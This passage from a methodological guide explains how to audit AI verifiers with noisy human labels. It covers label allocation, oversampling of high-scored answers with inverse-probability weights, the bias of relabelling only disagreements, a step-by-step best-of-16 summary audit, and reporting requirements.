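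With a fixed number of labels, an auditor can compare two verifiers more reliably by labelling more outputs once than by labelling fewer outputs three times. If each label is right with probability q, using the majority of three labels instead of one multiplies the better verifier's expected lead by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5. Labelling three times as many outputs reduces the sampling error by a factor of √3, or 1.73. In the earlier example, two verifiers had accuracies of 88% and 85% and made different choices on 15% of pairs, and the labels had a flip rate of 0.161. With 720 labels and ties broken at random, the worse verifier would win about 15% of the time if the auditor used majorities of three on 240 pairs, but only 8% of the time with single labels on 720 pairs. With perfect labels on 240 pairs, it would still win 11% of the time.

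The proof covers only large budgets, but a numerical search over more than four billion combinations of settings found no exception at smaller ones. The result requires that unlabelled outputs cost little and that most annotators would label each output correctly. Label errors also must not be more common where the better verifier is right and the other is wrong. The earlier example of verifiers X and Y breaks this last condition, and taking the majority of five labels per pair there would turn Y's one-point deficit into a lead of about a quarter of a point.

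Dorner and Hardt make another exception for an auditor who needs a verifier's exact accuracy rather than its rank. Correcting that accuracy for label error or estimating the variance of the verifier's errors requires replicate labels or other outside information. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* likewise recommends having several experts in a medical study interpret the same data, to estimate how unreliable the experts are.

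The auditor doesn't have to label every output twice. In the running example, the true correlation is 0.845 and the labels have a reliability of two thirds. With 3,000 labels, and treating the observed correlation and the reliability as independent estimates, the approximate 95% intervals for the corrected correlation are as follows:

| Outputs with a second label | Total outputs | Interval |
|---|---|---|
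| 0 | 3,000 | no correction possible |
| 100 | 2,900 | ±0.073 |
| 300 | 2,700 | ±0.047 |
| 500 | 2,500 | ±0.040 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | ±0.036 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | ±0.037 |

Second labels on a fifth of the outputs therefore achieve most of the possible precision.

The number of different annotators also matters. Dorner and Hardt assume that each label comes from a fresh random draw of annotators, but many audits use the same few people for every label. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) had three annotators rate the emojis that language models produced for 290 sentences. Differences between annotators accounted for 22.1% of the total variation in ratings, and differences between models for 0.7%. The paper calculates that a reliability of 0.8 would take 27 annotators. Three annotators could not reach it however many sentences they rated, because each annotator's tastes affect every sentence and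 so do not average out. Leaving out one annotator changed the top-ranked model in two of the three possible cases.

If an output's true quality means the share of a population that prefers it, each output may need many more labels. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated different ways to divide a fixed number of annotator responses among items. On two datasets, some measures that depend on the distribution of responses reached statistical significance with only 1,000 responses in total, provided each item received 40 to 100.

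### Labelling more of the highest-scored answers

A random sample of outputs contains few of the answers that best-of-n would select. Of 5,000 randomly chosen answers, about 50 are in the top 1% of scores for their prompt. But Gui and colleagues calculated that 47% of best-of-64 selections come from that top 1%, so nearly half of the result depends on 1% of the labels.

The auditor can instead divide the answers into bands by score rank and label a larger fraction of the top band. Suppose that 1,000 prompts have 200 answers each, and that 60% of answers are correct in the top 1% of scores, 80% in the next 9% and 50% in the rest. The table compares two ways to allocate 5,000 labels, assuming that the share of correct answers is constant within each band and ignoring clustering by prompt.

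| | Random sample | More labels at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in the top 1% | 50 | 1,500 |
| Labels in the next 9% | 450 | 1,500 |
| Labels in the rest | 4,500 | 2,000 |
| 95% interval for the overall share correct | ±1.4 points | ±2.0 points |
| 95% interval for best-of-64 | ±6.7 points | ±1.6 points |

A plain average of the labels in the second design would give 62% correct, although the true share is 52.8%. To correct this, the auditor weights each label by the inverse of its selection probability. If answer i has label Gᵢ and had probability pᵢ of being in the sample, the estimated average is

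Σ(Gᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(1/pᵢ)

The auditor labels 1,500 of the 2,000 answers in the top band, so each of those labels has a weight of 1.33. Each label in the bottom band has a weight of 90. The auditor uses the same weights to calculate correlations and error rates, because a sample with extra high-scored answers has a different spread of scores and quality from the full pool. For best-of-64, the auditor multiplies each band's average by the probability that the selected answer comes from that band, then adds the products to get 70.5%.

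This method does not require calibrated scores. Choi and colleagues used it to estimate the accuracy of GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, grouping the answers into bands by the model's stated confidence. With 200 answers labeled, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every band got the same number of labels, and 2.46 when each band's share of the labels matched its share of the answers. Equal numbers did worse because most answers fell into one or two bands.

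*Neyman allocation*, the best allocation for estimating an average, gives each band labels in proportion to its weight in the average times the standard deviation of quality within the band. For overall accuracy, the weight is the band's share of the answers. For best-of-64, it is the probability that the selected answer comes from the band. In the example, the best-of-64 allocation would put about 52% of the labels in the top 1%, 47% in the next 9% and almost none in the rest. An auditor who also wants to measure the verifier's errors on ordinary answers should label a reasonable number of those too.

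Neyman allocation needs standard deviations that the auditor does not know in advance. Choi and colleagues therefore label about ten answers per band as a pilot, then allocate the remaining labels. But pooling the two rounds introduces bias. If all ten pilot answers in a band happen to be correct, the band looks uniform and gets few further labels, so those ten answers have a large influence on its average. Choi and colleagues avoid this by using the pilot labels only for the pilot answers themselves and estimating the rest of the band from the second round alone.

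Selecting by score also affects methods that combine a few human labels with many verdicts from a judge. The formulas that Chen and colleagues compare assume that outputs are chosen for human labelling independently of both the judge's verdict and the human label. An auditor who labels high-scored answers at a higher rate has to add the selection weights to these formulas.

### Relabelling only the disagreements

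Expert labels are expensive, so it is tempting to use them only where the verifier contradicts the existing label. This makes the verifier look better than it is. Suppose that the verifier is 85% accurate, the labels are 90% accurate and their errors are independent:

| | Share of outputs | Does the expert check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 76.5% | no |
| Only the label wrong | 8.5% | yes |
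| Only the verifier wrong | 13.5% | yes |
| Both wrong | 1.5% | no |

The verifier agrees with 78% of the labels. If a perfect expert checks the other 22% of outputs, the expert will find that the verifier was right on 8.5% of all outputs, which raises its measured accuracy to 86.5%. Its true accuracy is 85%. The measured figure is 1.5 points too high because the verifier and the label are both wrong on 1.5% of outputs, and the expert never sees these because the two agree. The bias grows when the verifier and the labels share more errors. If both are wrong on 5% of outputs and the verifier's true accuracy is still 85%, its measured accuracy is 90%.

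Medical researchers call this practice *discrepant resolution* or *discrepancy analysis*. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles on evaluating tests without a perfect reference, advises against it because it produces biased estimates. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* also has a special focus on its problems.

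The remedy is to check a random sample of the agreements as well. With 10,000 outputs, the expert would relabel all 2,200 disagreements and, say, 800 of the 7,800 agreements. About 15 of those 800 should be wrong, which scales up to about 150 among all the agreements, or 1.5% of the outputs. Subtracting this from 86.5% gives the correct 85%, with a 95% interval of about ±0.7 points. Relabelling 3,000 outputs chosen at random would also give an unbiased estimate, but with a wider interval of ±1.1 points.

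Umemneku Chikere and colleagues caution that more research is needed on whether modified designs of this kind remove the bias. The expert may be wrong too. An expert who mislabels 2% of outputs at random would appear to find mistakes in about 3.9% of the agreements instead of 1.9%, and the estimated accuracy would fall to 83.6%. The expert also must not know which outputs are disagreements, or they may scrutinize the two groups differently.

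Selective relabelling does less harm when the auditor compares two verifiers. From a set of 990 items, Li and colleagues checked all 163 on which either JEV or GPT-6 contradicted the label, plus 20 controls. Both verifiers agreed with the label on every unchecked item, so any wrong label there raised both scores equally and left the difference between them unchanged. The individual accuracies remain uncertain, because even if all 20 controls had been labelled correctly, a random sample of that size would be consistent with errors in up to 14% of the remaining labels.

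Labels repaired this way are also biased against a verifier that was not in the audit. If that verifier is right where JEV, GPT-6 and the original label were all wrong, the repaired dataset still counts its answer as a mistake.

### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to audit a verifier that will choose the best of 16 summaries of a news report.

1. The auditor first defines true quality, for instance as the average rating that trained editors would give for accuracy and coverage. Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several labels on a small sample at this stage, to find ambiguities in the instructions before the main round.
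2. The auditor draws 500 reports at random from those that users submit, and has the deployed language model write 32 summaries of each. The pool needs at least 16 summaries per report to cover best-of-16.
3. The verifier scores all 16,000 summaries. For each report the auditor selects the two with the highest scores and four others at random, which have weights of 1 and 7.5. One editor rates all six in random order without seeing the scores, so that the editor's strictness cancels out within the report. For a random 150 reports, a second editor independently rates the same six summaries. The audit uses many editors and 3,900 labels.
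4. The auditor estimates the label error from the 150 reports with two sets of ratings, using deviations from each report's average. Estimating it separately for the top two summaries and the other four shows whether editors make more mistakes on high-scored summaries.
5. The auditor applies the covariance formulas, with the selection weights, to get the verifier's error variance and its corrected within-prompt correlation. Pass/fail labels would require the matrix inversion instead.
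6. To get confidence intervals, the auditor draws 500 reports with replacement from the original 500, keeping each report's summaries, ratings and weights together, and repeats steps 4 and 5. Li and colleagues used 2,000 such resamples, grouped by source question. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.
7. Finally, the auditor repeats the calculation with different assumptions about shared error.

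Step 6 matters because errors cluster by prompt. Gupta and Joshi report a study of answer checkers in which errors had an intraclass correlation of 0.53. If errors on the six summaries were equally correlated, treating them as independent would make the interval for an error rate about half as wide as it should be. The auditor should also repeat the analysis leaving out each editor in turn, because resampling reports does not show how much the results depend on the choice of editors.

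For step 7, suppose that the auditor observes the figures from the running example: a score variance of 1.4 and a covariance of 1 between the score and each label and between the two labels. Let v be the variance of the error that the two editors share, and c its covariance with the verifier's error. The estimated error variance is then

Var(e) = 1.4 − (1 − c)²/(1 − v)

| Shared editor error (v) | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 |
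|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

The cells with dashes are impossible if the verifier shares only errors that mislead both editors. The same data are consistent with error variances from 0.15 to 0.69, and more labels from the same editors would not narrow this range. A smaller set of labels from a different kind of source, such as checks of each claim against the news report, could rule out part of the range.

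*The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that reads head scans for signs of stroke, did a similar analysis for pass/fail labels. It recalculated the software's accuracy for nine combinations of label error rates, then for 50,000 random draws from a plausible range. The researchers discarded draws that implied a negative number of patients and reported the share they kept, since a low share suggests that the assumed error rates do not fit the data.

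### What a report should state

Other researchers can redo the correction only if the report includes its inputs. Ideally the auditor publishes every individual label with an anonymous annotator number, the verifier's score, the prompt and the selection probability. Dorner and Hardt point out that if only majority labels are available, nobody else can study disagreement or combine the labels differently.

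If privacy rules out publishing individual labels, a few summary figures are enough for the main corrections:

- For numerical ratings, the report needs the variances of the scores and labels, the covariance between score and label, and the covariance between replicate labels, all within prompts.
- For pass/fail labels, it needs the counts for each combination of verdict and label in each score band, and the label error rates with the number of outputs behind them.
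- In both cases it should give the definition of true quality, the annotators' instructions, the model that wrote the outputs, the number of outputs per prompt and the unit of resampling.

The report should show the uncorrected results next to the corrected ones and state the assumptions about shared error behind each corrected figure. It should also explain how the auditor chose any outputs that experts relabelled. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for joint infections, kept its original comparison as the main result. The researchers investigated the disagreements and published their findings but did not use them to recalculate the test's accuracy.
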